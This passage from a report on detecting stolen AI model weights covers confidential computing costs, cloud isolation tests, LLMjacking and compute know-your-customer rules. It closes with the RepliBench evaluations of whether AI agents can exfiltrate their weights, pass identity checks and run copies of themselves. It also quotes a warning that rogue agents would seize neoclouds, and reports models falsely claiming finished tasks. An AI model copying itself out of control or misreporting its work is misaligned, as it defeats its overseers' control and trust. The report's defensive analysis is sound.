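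The mechanism is similar, except that the user's device does the job of the key service. The device trusts only server software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple publishes the programs so that outside researchers can inspect them, and gives researchers access to live servers in a special mode. A developer that wanted to protect its weights could publish its loading program too, since that program shouldn't contain secrets.

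At first the system ran only on Apple's own chips. In Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company announced that it would also run on Google Cloud, using Nvidia's AI chips and Intel processors with TDX. This puts Apple in roughly the position of an AI developer that relies on a partner cloud. TDX is also one of the products that TEE.fail defeated, so Apple's extra precautions are worth looking at closely:

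- Apple keeps a ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the system. Entries can be added but not removed or altered.
- For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers.
- Apple treats all the software on the server as security-critical, including the parts outside the protected virtual machine, and allows nobody privileged access to it.

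Apple says the ledger is meant to reduce the risk of tampered hardware entering the supply chain. It should also make a forged attestation less useful, because a machine that isn't on the ledger would stand out. Because two manufacturers are required, a key stolen from one company's chip shouldn't be enough on its own. These measures probably protect against the 2025 attacks better than anything in the basic design. However, Apple was still phasing them in during a summer preview, and no published test shows how well they work.

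Apple's privacy rules would also conflict with some detection methods. Its servers are not allowed to keep personal data after sending the answer, even in logs or for debugging, but the replay check requires stored prompts and answers. A developer that wanted both similar privacy rules and the replay check would have to keep those records inside protected memory, delete them quickly, and persuade users that it had done so.

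Other companies sell confidential inference to businesses. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses Intel's attestation service to check its servers before a customer sends any data, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Cohere calls the service independent, and it is independent of Cohere and the cloud operator, but if the server has an Intel processor, Intel also made the hardware that produced the proof. Google Cloud offers tools that let an application encrypt its prompts so that only an attested server can read them.

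*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, estimates about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such systems by mid-2027. The post argues that the same protections would guard both users' messages and the weights. If so, customers who want privacy could end up paying for much of the security that the weights need.

### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows AI systems down by an amount that depends heavily on the workload. The chips calculate almost as fast as usual. Most of the delay comes from moving data between the main processor and the AI chip, as *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found for language models on Hopper chips.

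Confidential computing causes almost no slowdown when the chip does a lot of calculation for each piece of data it receives. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured less than 1% extra delay with a model of about 32 billion weights and long prompts. Busy commercial services move data more often. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested two Blackwell systems and found much larger losses. Nvidia says inference on the same hardware generation reaches up to 98% of normal performance, which is a best case.

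Confidential computing can slow training on several chips far more than it slows inference. mohakchugh's *GPU Confidential Computing* reports small overhead for inference on Hopper, but cites a 2025 study of distributed training in which the slowdown reached 41 times.

| Chips | Workload | Cost of protection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | Qwen-32B, prompts of about 8,000 tokens | Under 1% more delay | Hazy Research |
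| Hopper | Inference with various language models | Below 7% for most requests | Zhu and colleagues, quoted by mohakchugh |
| Hopper | Training across several chips | Up to 41 times slower | 2025 study cited by mohakchugh |
| Blackwell | Inference | About 2% at best | Nvidia |
| B300 (Blackwell) | Matrix multiplication only | 0.2% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 and RTX Pro 6000 (Blackwell) | Serving language models, with Intel TDX | 13% to 27% less output | Yin and Wang |

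With a loss of 13% to 27%, a provider needs about 15% to 37% more chips to serve the same customers. That would be a serious expense for a large developer, and could easily determine whether it protects all its servers or only those running its most dangerous models. Yin and Wang also found that restoring a saved conversation from the processor's memory could take more than twice as long, which users would notice.

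Most of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. Nvidia sells the chips, and Phala, where Yin and Wang work, sells confidential cloud services. Phala has no obvious reason to exaggerate the performance overhead, so its higher figures are probably the better guide for a busy service. Independent measurements are scarce. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) report finding only one earlier public paper on Hopper systems with several chips.

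The slowdown in training matters because readable weights exist from the start of training, long before the developer encrypts a finished model for its inference servers. No developer would train a frontier model in protected memory if the slowdown were anything like 41-fold. Hardware encryption of the links should reduce the slowdown on newer chips, but nobody has published a measurement for a training run across thousands of them.

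## Weak isolation and stolen accounts at AI clouds

When a server loads weights outside protected memory, their security depends on ordinary tenant isolation, the separation between customers who share a cloud. Containers separate programs that run on the same operating system, while virtual machines have their own operating systems but share hardware. A customer who rents "bare metal" gets the whole server but usually still shares the provider's network, storage and monitoring tools. A flaw in any of these layers can let one customer reach another's files, though a thief who has a customer's password may not need such a flaw.

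### The SemiAnalysis tests

The research firm SemiAnalysis rates "neoclouds", younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips. From April to July 2026, it ran extensive tests on 32 clusters that 25 providers had given it for the ratings. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes how much of other customers' data and equipment the testers could reach. They relied on published flaws, some more than three years old, and on mistakes in the providers' settings, and developed no new attacks.

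| Where the gap was | What the testers could reach | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Shared monitoring system | Logs and performance figures of every customer, including banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency | The provider fixed it within a week |
| Shared software for managing machines | Details of other customers, and the ability to run programs in a second account that the testers owned | The provider fixed it after reminders over a few months |
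| Internal network of one provider | The names of 532 machines and connection points, some belonging to other customers | The testers stopped and told the provider what to change |
| Internal network of another provider | 80 machines, although the testers had only four | The provider blamed a rushed setup and had to correct it |
| Containers at several providers | Full control of the surrounding virtual machine | The testers did not try to break out of the virtual machine |

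The second case was the most serious, because running programs in another customer's account can expose almost anything that customer keeps there. One of the customers sharing the same machines was a well-known company that sells inference on open models to the public. Nanos and colleagues write that its users' data was exposed to every other customer on that infrastructure.

The testers don't report reaching anyone's model weights. The article describes no provider that noticed the intrusion before the testers pointed it out. This is weak evidence about detection, because the providers knew evaluators were on their machines and may have ignored odd behavior.

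Some providers responded slowly, not at all, or with hostility, and SemiAnalysis then took the details to those providers' customers and investors. By publication, each provider had confirmed a fix in writing or the testers had verified one. The article doesn't name the providers with the worst gaps, but it names Microsoft's Azure for running an Nvidia driver below the recommended minimum version, which is much less serious than a demonstrated break-in.

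SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest here. It sells market data and consulting, and its security article previewed its next ratings. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 providers in September and awarded medals to only 19. SemiAnalysis gains from alarming headlines, and providers have reason to stay on good terms with it.

The individual findings still seem credible, because the providers could check them and fixed what the testers reported. After an earlier round of tests, one provider's marketing team, worried about the brand, twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a sentence about visible machines. The team said engineers had since fixed the problem, which is close to admitting that it had existed. The word "most" in the headline has less support, since the article describes individual cases and doesn't count how many of the 25 providers had each problem.

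### Weights within a neighbor's reach

Developers of frontier models are probably less exposed than these results suggest. According to Nanos and colleagues, these developers rent bare-metal servers and generally give the cloud's staff only read access to their systems. The risk is greater for smaller developers, and for businesses that adapt an open model with their own data and keep it on shared machines. Confidential computing should help both groups, because its makers do intend it to keep out other customers.

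A neighboring customer could also copy the files from the victim's storage to its own server without sending them through the victim's gateway or across the provider's border. The victim's egress limit would then not apply, and no egress charge would appear. Only the provider's internal flow records would show the transfer.

Suspicious traffic should be easier to spot between two customers than inside a training cluster, because unrelated companies have almost no reason to exchange data over a cloud's internal network. A provider could list the few pairs of customers that have asked for such a connection and investigate traffic between any others. This would miss a thief who used the victim's own machines, but it should cause few false alarms.

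The monitoring case shows that a provider's records also need protection. The records in that case included how busy each customer's chips were, how much storage the customer used and how many requests its models answered. A provider would want these figures to investigate a theft, but a thief could use them to choose which customers to target.

Patching is the more basic remedy, but only a handful of the neoclouds tested had an automated way to follow security bulletins. Most of the others updated their software monthly or less often.

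### Stolen accounts and what they cost

Criminals who steal a company's keys or passwords can use or resell its paid access to AI models, leaving the company with the bill. Security firms call this LLMjacking. In *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), Sysdig warned that an attack could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day.

Investigators have since seen losses on that scale. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group published on November 2 with Mandiant, Google's incident response business, draws on real break-ins. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes its figures of more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day and as much as $1 million at some organizations before anyone revoked the access. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transportation companies.

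Much of the volume comes from resale. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a reseller who offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while a victim absorbed almost $1 million in costs. Another intruder made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Shivam (2026) reports a faster case from the security company CrowdStrike, with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. At that speed, a monthly invoice would arrive too late to limit losses, and a victim could lose $100,000 before seeing even a daily spending report.

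In several of Google's cases, the victim had never used the AI services before the intruder activated them. Google advises treating any unauthorized activation as a critical security event. This seems the best of its recommended signals, because activation happens before the spending starts and is rare in normal business. A company that adds ten AI services a year would get ten alerts, and somebody should be able to explain each one.

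New keys and accounts are another early sign. The incident response company Blackpanda describes a Singapore logistics group whose infrastructure team, in June 2026, found access keys and service accounts (accounts for programs instead of people) that nobody had requested. The description comes from marketing material, so it is only an illustration.

Google's other recommendations, which mostly limit the damage, include spending caps, quotas for each model, keys that work only with certain models, searches for accidentally published keys, and multifactor authentication that resists phishing. A cap works even if nobody is watching, but it can cut off a legitimate service on a busy day. Some attackers got around usage limits, and TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that one checked the cloud's billing pages to see how much the victim was losing.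 Spending alerts should therefore go somewhere an intruder in the cloud account can't read or delete them.

Many companies send their AI requests through a gateway, a program that forwards them to various model providers and often holds the keys for all of them. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, Microsoft, 2026) examines attacks in which intruders stole credentials from such systems, kept long-term access and mined cryptocurrency. Mining needs steady, heavy computation, while a gateway mostly forwards text, so high processor use on a gateway is suspicious even when the number of AI requests looks normal.

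### From stolen access to stolen weights

The October breaches at Fireworks AI connect this kind of crime to model weights. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) reports that Fireworks attributes the breaches to a group that sells stolen access to AI models, but could not confirm this. If Fireworks is right, criminals seeking access to models also got within reach of customers' unfinished models. A company that finds stolen keys in use should check what else those keys give access to, even if the usage on its bill seems to explain the theft.

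The damage also spread to Fireworks' customers through keys. The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage folder, and David reports that the folder contained further credentials, which led to a tampered software extension. David recommends restricting each key to the networks a vendor uses and practicing how to cut a vendor off quickly. How quickly a customer can do that depends on when it learns of the breach. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that Fireworks notified customers of the October 24 intrusion on November 9. For those 16 days, a customer might not have known to search its own logs.

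Other thieves take models on purpose. In *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, Mitchell (2026) describes a healthcare case in which attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model, then threatened to publish them unless the victim paid. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cybersecurity Monday* that neoclouds and companies that serve models have become targets. They list recent breaches at Lightning AI and Railway alongside the one at Fireworks.

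### Running a copy under another customer's name

A stolen cloud account also gives someone who already has the weights chips to run them on. Any identity checks by the provider would have been done on the account's real owner. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used a container belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

Suspected spies have already run an AI model in victims' clouds, though it was one that anyone can download. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked group called UNC6508 of installing the model in cloud environments it had broken into. This gave the group free computing and let it avoid some of the monitoring that commercial AI services apply to their users, so detection depended more on the victims' own security controls. In some earlier break-ins at research organizations, the same group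 went unnoticed for more than a year.

Stolen weights would look much the same to the provider. In a September 2026 post that Nanos and colleagues quote, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned that the next AI agents to go rogue would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves.

The bill for such a copy could be far smaller than the bills in Google's report. If a two-terabyte model ran on 16 chips at \$3 per chip-hour, it would cost \$1,152 a day, about 1% of the \$100,000 that some LLMjacking victims lost in a day. That would more than double the bill of a customer who normally spends \$1,000 a day, but add only 0.2% to the bill of one who spends \$500,000. A stolen model is therefore hardest to detect from total spending when it runs in a large AI company's account.

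An attacker can leave a better trace by renting chips than by paying for them. Clouds commonly limit how many AI chips an account may use until its owner asks for more. In one intrusion that Mitchell describes, the attacker switched on AI services, created machines and requested a higher chip quota. The provider receives such a request before the model can run at full scale, so it can delay the request until someone at the customer confirms it.

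### What the provider sees and what the customer knows

A provider sees many accounts at once but rarely knows what its customers plan to do. A customer knows its own plans and sees only its own account. Most signals need both kinds of knowledge:

| Signal | What the provider can compare | What the customer can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in from a new address | Whether the same address is entering other, unrelated accounts | Whether the employee is traveling or has left the company |
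| AI service switched on | Whether other accounts show the same sequence of commands | Whether anyone planned to use it |
| Request for more AI chips | Whether the account has ever used such chips | Which project needs them |
| Jump in spending | How unusual the jump is among similar customers | Whether a product launch explains it |
| New key or service account | Whether the pattern matches known break-ins | Whether anybody requested it |
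| Traffic to another customer's machine | Whether the two accounts have an approved connection | Whether the two companies work together |

A cloud provider is better placed than its customers to detect an intruder who uses many accounts. If one IP address signs in to accounts at 30 unrelated companies in an hour, each company sees a single odd login, and only the provider can see that the logins are connected. The customer is better placed to detect an intruder who uses one account carefully, because the activity may be unusual for that customer but normal for the cloud as a whole.

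Sending alerts to customers also makes false alarms easier to handle. If 0.1% of a provider's 100,000 customers had a legitimate but unusual jump in chip use each day, the provider would face 100 false alarms a day, and its staff would have no way to tell which were harmless. If the provider asked each affected customer instead, the average customer would get a question about once every three years and could probably answer it in minutes. Customers who never reply, likely including some with abandoned accounts, would remain a problem.

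Ticong points out that resetting a stolen account's password doesn't remove machines or scheduled jobs the intruder has already created, so a stolen model could keep running after the owner recovers the account. After a confirmed theft, Ticong advises ending active sessions and replacing exposed keys first, then removing what the intruder left. Investigators who suspect stolen weights have a further reason to copy those machines' storage before deleting anything, since it may be the only evidence of whose model was running.

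## Identity checks on customers who rent computing

A thief without a stolen cloud account has to open a new one, and the provider can then ask who is renting. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules have long required banks to identify their customers, but cloud companies mostly haven't had to. When the US Commerce Department asked cloud companies in 2021 what they collected from new customers, the only common practice in the replies was collecting an email address and a means of payment.

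In January 2024 the department proposed to change that. It appears never to have issued a final rule, but the proposal describes KYC duties for rented computing in unusual detail.

### The 2024 proposal

The proposal drew on two executive orders. Donald Trump signed the first on January 19, 2021, because foreign hackers were renting American servers, using them for attacks and moving on before investigators could trace them. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI added duties concerning foreign resellers and the training of large models. The proposal's official text is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

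The rule would have covered any service that lets customers install their own software, from a free trial of a virtual machine to a whole rented server. It would have applied to American providers, including resellers, but not to their foreign subsidiaries.

| Customer | What the provider would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Anyone opening an account | Collect name, address, email, telephone number, source of payment and the IP addresses used to reach the account |
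| Customer with only American owners | Nothing more, once the provider had established this |
| Foreign customer, or a company with a foreign owner | Verify identity and keep the evidence for two years after the account closes or was last used |
| Foreign reseller | Make sure it runs equivalent checks, and end the relationship within 30 days if it doesn't fix known problems |
| Foreign customer training a large AI model | Report the training to the Commerce Department within 15 days |

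If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had "substantial control" over it. Providers could have used documents or other methods of their choice, as long as these gave them a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would also have needed a plan for customers they could not verify, such as refusing the account, restricting it or watching it more closely. Every year they would have had to certify their procedures to the department and count the customers they had failed to identify.

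Resellers mattered because a hacker could rent American servers through a foreign company that kept no records, leaving investigators with nobody useful to subpoena. An American provider would have had to list all its foreign resellers and hand over any reseller's written procedures within ten days of a request.

The duty to report training applied when a provider knew about it, and "knowledge" included deliberately avoiding the facts. The department left the definition of a large model to later rules, though Biden's order had set an interim threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. A report would have named the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also have described how the trained weights were protected and any unauthorized access to weights in the previous four years.

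That last item is the only part of the proposal that deals directly with stolen weights, and it applies only to training for foreign customers. An American developer whose weights were stolen while it was training a model for itself would not have had to report the theft.

Providers that ran a program to detect and deter abuse could also have applied for an exemption from the identity checks. The program would have had to look for warning signs such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. The department would also have considered whether the provider shared data with other providers through a privacy-protecting consortium. For detecting stolen weights, this alternative looks more promising than the identity checks because it continues after the account opens. A consortium might also notice when a customer turned away by one provider tries others.

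### What happened to the proposal

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the stated basis for the training reports and the reseller checks. The revocation did not affect Trump's own 2021 order, so the department could probably still revive the basic duty to verify foreign customers. Since then, policy has focused on keeping Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy.

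A few days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It also gave cloud companies a warning sign, quoted in the Bureau's *AI Diffusion Rule*. If a provider helped train a model with controlled weights for a company from outside a list of approved countries, it was to presume there was a substantial risk that the weights would go abroad without a license. This was the closest American rules came to making compute providers consider where weights end up.

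In May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce the framework, and it published guidance for companies that sell advanced chips or access to them, listing warning signs to look for. The signs included a customer with no history of buying such chips before October 2022, and a data center whose operator could not show that it had the power and cooling to run them. The department also warned providers that they might need a license if they knew a customer from China or another embargoed country was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance explained existing law and did not require cloud companies to verify every customer.

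One obstacle to a wider rule is that the bureau has not treated cloud computing services as exports, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau authority over remote access to controlled technology, including the power to require licenses and impose penalties. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), and by mid-November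 only the House had passed it.

Two other measures give providers or chip buyers a role in checking users. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) makes certain chip exports to China conditional on know-your-customer (KYC) checks to guard against unauthorized remote users. In June, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). If the final wording is broad enough to cover stolen weights, the bill could help providers report suspected theft when they have no proof and may otherwise hesitate to share customer records.

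The strongest measure now in force is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. It requires data centers to conduct "robust due diligence" on customers, including a check for direct or indirect ownership by people in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centers serving companies from those countries must identify their end users.

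Because the bureau's authority over cloud services is uncertain, the rule regulates the chips instead. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies from the listed countries. A data center that already provides that much must get a license within 90 days or risk restrictions on future chip supplies. Although the rule tightens controls on who rents chips, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it also removes the export classification specific to model weights.

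### The EU, the UK and China

Neither the EU nor the UK seems to have a comparable duty. The EU's AI Act regulates mainly the companies that develop or use AI systems. Its NIS2 cybersecurity directive makes cloud companies secure their networks and report serious incidents. NIS2 also calls for accurate records of who registers domain names, but not of who rents servers. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, concerns the security of data centers and other essential services, not the identity of their customers.

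China has the broadest identity rules. Its cybersecurity and counterterrorism laws require many internet businesses to check customers' identities, and Chinese cloud providers generally ask for real-name registration before renting out a server. These rules serve general policing and state control, and don't require a provider to determine what model a customer is running. A foreign developer whose weights were found on a Chinese cloud could not count on seeing the customer's identity records.

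### Providers as a point of oversight

Egan and Heim (2023) argued for such duties in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, before the Commerce Department published its proposal. They argued that advanced AI depends on large amounts of computing, so the companies that supply it are a practical place for oversight. Providers can check individual customers, whereas a ban on chip exports affects a whole country. Their scheme called for a computing threshold that the government would adjust over time, clear instructions on records and reports, enough government expertise to run it, and coordination with other countries.

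*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break the rules. It argued that verification need not involve reading customers' data, because providers can tell roughly how much computing a customer used, and whether the customer was training a model or running one, from information they largely already have.

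The amount follows from the bill. If a customer rents $n$ chips for a time $t$, and each can perform $p$ operations a second and is busy for a fraction $u$ of its capacity, the total is

$$C = n\,p\,u\,t.$$

The provider knows the number of chips $n$, their peak speed $p$ and the rental time $t$ exactly. The fraction of capacity used, $u$, can't exceed 1, so the provider also knows the most computing the customer could have done. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days and each can perform $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second. The maximum is about $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations, above the threshold of $10^{26}$ in Biden's order. At a more typical 40% of capacity, the total would be about $6 \times 10^{25}$, below the threshold. The provider would have reason to ask the customer about the work, but couldn't tell from the bill alone whether it had crossed the threshold.

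Telling training from running a model takes a little more information, most of which the provider collects to keep its machines working:

| Record | Large training run | Running a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented | Often thousands, for weeks or months | Anything from one server to thousands |
| Chip activity | High and steady | Usually rises and falls with demand |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy across the whole cluster | Mostly within the small group of chips that shares one copy |
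| Storage | Large snapshots saved again and again | A large file read when the service starts |
| Traffic with the outside | Little after the training data has arrived | Prompts coming in and answers going out |

Some jobs don't fit these typical patterns. A company that runs a model overnight on a backlog of documents keeps its chips as busy as a training run does. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, includes long stretches of generating text. A provider would probably do well at recognizing a very large training run and much worse at classifying a job that uses a few dozen chips.

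### How well the rules fit stolen weights

These rules target foreign customers and large amounts of computing, but running a stolen model may involve neither. The 16 chips needed to run a two-terabyte model could together perform about $3.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second at the speed assumed above, so they would need about a century to reach $10^{26}$ operations. Even then, the 2024 proposal would not have required a report, because the customer would not have trained a model.

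The November 2026 rule has a lower threshold, but it is still high for detecting unauthorized copies. It applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip speed adjusted for the number of bits each calculation uses. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Sixteen of the newer B200 chips together score about 576,000, or 5% of the threshold. A data center could therefore host around 20 copies, each running on sixteen B200s, for customers from the listed countries before reaching the threshold, if it served no other customers from those countries.

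The rule is more likely to apply to a thief who plans to use the model on a large scale. A company that wanted to sell a stolen model to millions of users would need thousands of chips, and so would an AI agent trying to run very many copies of itself. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold counts chips across linked data centers, so splitting the work among them would not avoid it. The rule might therefore limit how extensively some foreign companies could use stolen weights, without doing much to reveal that they had them.

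Nationality is a poor way to screen for this kind of theft. Under the 2024 proposal, an American insider could have opened an account by showing only that its owners were American. In a case like Linwei Ding's, knowing the account holder's name helps only if somebody compares it with the list of people who had access to the files. A developer could ask its main providers to make this comparison for employees who handle weights, with the employees' consent, but none of the rules above require it.

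Customers may also lie about who they are, use a front company or steal an account that has already passed the checks. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can pass the checks. Agents also raise a separate problem, because the proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual, meaning a human being. If an agent controlled an account opened in a willing person's name, the provider could verify that person correctly and still not know what was running the account.

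None of the checks apply to a thief who already owns suitable chips. Sixteen such chips fit in two ordinary AI servers, so a thief wouldn't need a large data center. The 2024 proposal also left out wholly foreign providers. The 2026 rule covers many of them because they need American chips, but only when they serve customers from the listed countries.

Identity records would probably be most useful after a developer has discovered a theft. Suppose a developer tells a cloud provider that a two-terabyte file of model weights was stolen from its network on March 3. The provider searches for customers who received about that much data in the following month and rented at least 16 AI chips, and finds 200. If it has verified 190 of them as established businesses and universities with a plausible reason for renting the chips, its staff can start with the other ten. Without identity records, they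 would have to treat all 200 alike. The search would miss a thief who compressed the file, waited more than a month to upload it, or used another provider.

The two-year retention period suits such searches reasonably well. Google discovered Ding's earlier uploads about 19 months after they began. Under the proposal, the two years would have started only when the account was closed or last used, so the identity records would still have existed. But the proposal did not require providers to keep network flow records for as long, and the search above would not work without them.

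### Objections and replies

Several companies and groups that commented on the plan in 2021 doubted that it would work, because skilled attackers know how to get past identity checks. This is a good reason not to rely on the checks alone. But creating a false identity takes time and money, and using one can leave a payment record or an IP address that investigators can link to other evidence. The checks can also be worthwhile even if they stop only less-prepared thieves, since many of the criminals who sell stolen access to AI models want quick money.

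Cost was the most common complaint. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the whole rule would cost American companies between about \$271,000 and \$172 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the bureau did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or more than 1,800. It expected each identity check to take an employee 20 minutes and cost \$39. Even its high estimate assumed only 1,000 new accounts per company each year, which looks far too low for the largest cloud providers. A provider that opened a million foreign accounts a year would pay \$39 million at the same rate, though it would presumably automate most of the work.

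Limiting the duty to customers who rent AI chips would avoid most of this expense. Egan and Heim also wanted a threshold, to spare customers with no part in frontier AI. A threshold meant to catch the use of stolen weights would have to be much lower than one meant to catch training, but checks at that level seem affordable. Sixteen chips at \$3 an hour each cost \$48 an hour, so a \$39 check costs less than the first hour's rent. A sensible rule could require identity checks for everyone who rents that many chips and reports only for much larger jobs. Small providers would still face fixed costs. The bureau expected each company to spend between about \$4,900 and \$39,600 a year just on updating its procedures.

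Commenters worried about conflicts with European and Californian data protection law. The bureau dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, calling it unduly burdensome and unnecessary. It also proposed that only employees with a need to know could open the records. These limits help, but a store of customers' addresses and identity papers is still a target. The intruder in the Fireworks AI case, for example, used the company's credentials to read driver's license data. A journalist or dissident who rents a server has more to fear from such a leak than a thief who rents one under a false name. Exempting small rentals of ordinary computing would protect many such people and would barely hinder the detection of stolen frontier models, which need AI chips.

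Commenters also warned that customers would move to foreign providers, mainly because of a separate power in the proposal that would have let the Commerce Secretary restrict or ban accounts linked to particular countries or people. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the Secretary would have to weigh the competitive damage before using that power. That reply doesn't cover the ordinary identity checks, which could also drive some customers away. Egan and Heim proposed addressing this by persuading other countries to adopt similar rules. The 2026 rule relies more on pressure, and the bureau says countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chip exports.

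When suspect customers move to another provider, it harms detection more than export policy. If the new provider has fewer chips and worse service, export controls have still achieved something. But a thief who needs only 16 chips can use almost any provider, and the one with the weakest checks may also keep the poorest records.

### When the provider can't look inside

A provider can check who a customer is even when confidential computing keeps it from reading what the customer runs. It can also tell how large the job is, since it still counts the chips, sends the bill and carries the network traffic. The methods that Heim and colleagues describe would therefore still work for spotting a large training run.

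Protected memory prevents the provider from investigating a suspicion about a small job, because an examination of the machine would find only encrypted data. Without this protection, the provider could in principle examine a suspect's machine, with legal authority, and compare the model there with a sample from the developer. From outside, a hospital protecting patients' records and a thief hiding a stolen model both look like a verified customer who uploads a large encrypted file and rents two servers.

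Providers could ask unknown customers who use protected memory to prove which model they are running. The protected program could calculate a fingerprint of the weights it loads and include it in the hardware's signed statement. If the fingerprint matched a freely downloadable model, the provider could identify the model without seeing the customer's prompts. Banning protected memory for unknown customers would take privacy away from honest newcomers and weaken the same technology that AI developers want for protecting their own weights.

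The physical attacks of 2025 would matter less in this arrangement than when a developer is trying to keep its weights from a cloud provider. The suspect is the customer, who normally has no physical access to the server, and the provider knows which processors it owns. But the provider would have to trust the loading program to report the weights truthfully. The general-purpose loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend would need this reporting feature added.

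A fingerprint that matches no public model would be weak evidence of theft. Many businesses retrain open models on their own data, and every retrained copy has a new fingerprint. If 1,000 customers used protected memory and 600 ran unmodified public models, the provider could clear those 600 but would still have 400 private models it could not identify. Some owners could prove where their model came from, for example with a signed record of its training run, but others would have no such record, especially if they trained the model before anyone asked for one.

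## Tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves to new machines

Identity checks are designed for human applicants. To run a copy of itself outside its developer's control, an AI agent would have to get past these checks as well as the controls on weight files and outgoing traffic. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a benchmark of the necessary skills. Models at the time had only some of these skills. A year later, a newer model could carry out most of the steps in four out of five attempts, though only against undefended machines.

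### RepliBench

AISI's *RepliBench* divides the problem into four abilities, and those abilities into 20 evaluations, each a family of related tasks. AISI's announcement gives the total number of tasks as 65 in the text and 86 in a caption. RepliBench did not test detection, so the last column of the table is inferred from the records providers keep.

| Ability | Example of a task | Models in early 2025 | Where a real attempt might show up |
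|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Move weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled with the more realistic defenses | Access logs, outgoing traffic |
| Obtaining computing and money | Open a cloud account, pass an identity check | Good with providers' websites, failed the identity check | Identity records, billing |
| Running on new machines | Set up a copy that can set up further copies | Struggled | Chip rental, storage use |
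| Persisting there | Run a network of machines to a fixed specification | Struggled | Machines nobody can account for |

AISI tested seven models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest versions. These scores are pass@10, the chance that at least one attempt in ten succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

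$$\text{pass@10} = 1 - (1-p)^{10},$$

so a model that succeeds in only 6.7% of its attempts already scores 50%. This is a fair measure of what a model might achieve with enough tries. But on a real network the failed tries could leave suspicious entries in somebody's logs, and the score ignores them.

The models failed completely at the identity check, although AISI described the simulated system as simple. AISI expected scores to improve substantially because better image generators had come out since the test, so the result is a poor reason to trust identity checks today.

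Some failures had little to do with ability. Models sometimes reported finishing a task they had not started, skipped parts that looked unethical, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. A model trained differently, or with its safeguards removed, might have scored higher.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives later scores for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models, which AISI didn't name, exceeded 60%. The models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at running copies and keeping them going. AISI has apparently published no newer RepliBench scores.

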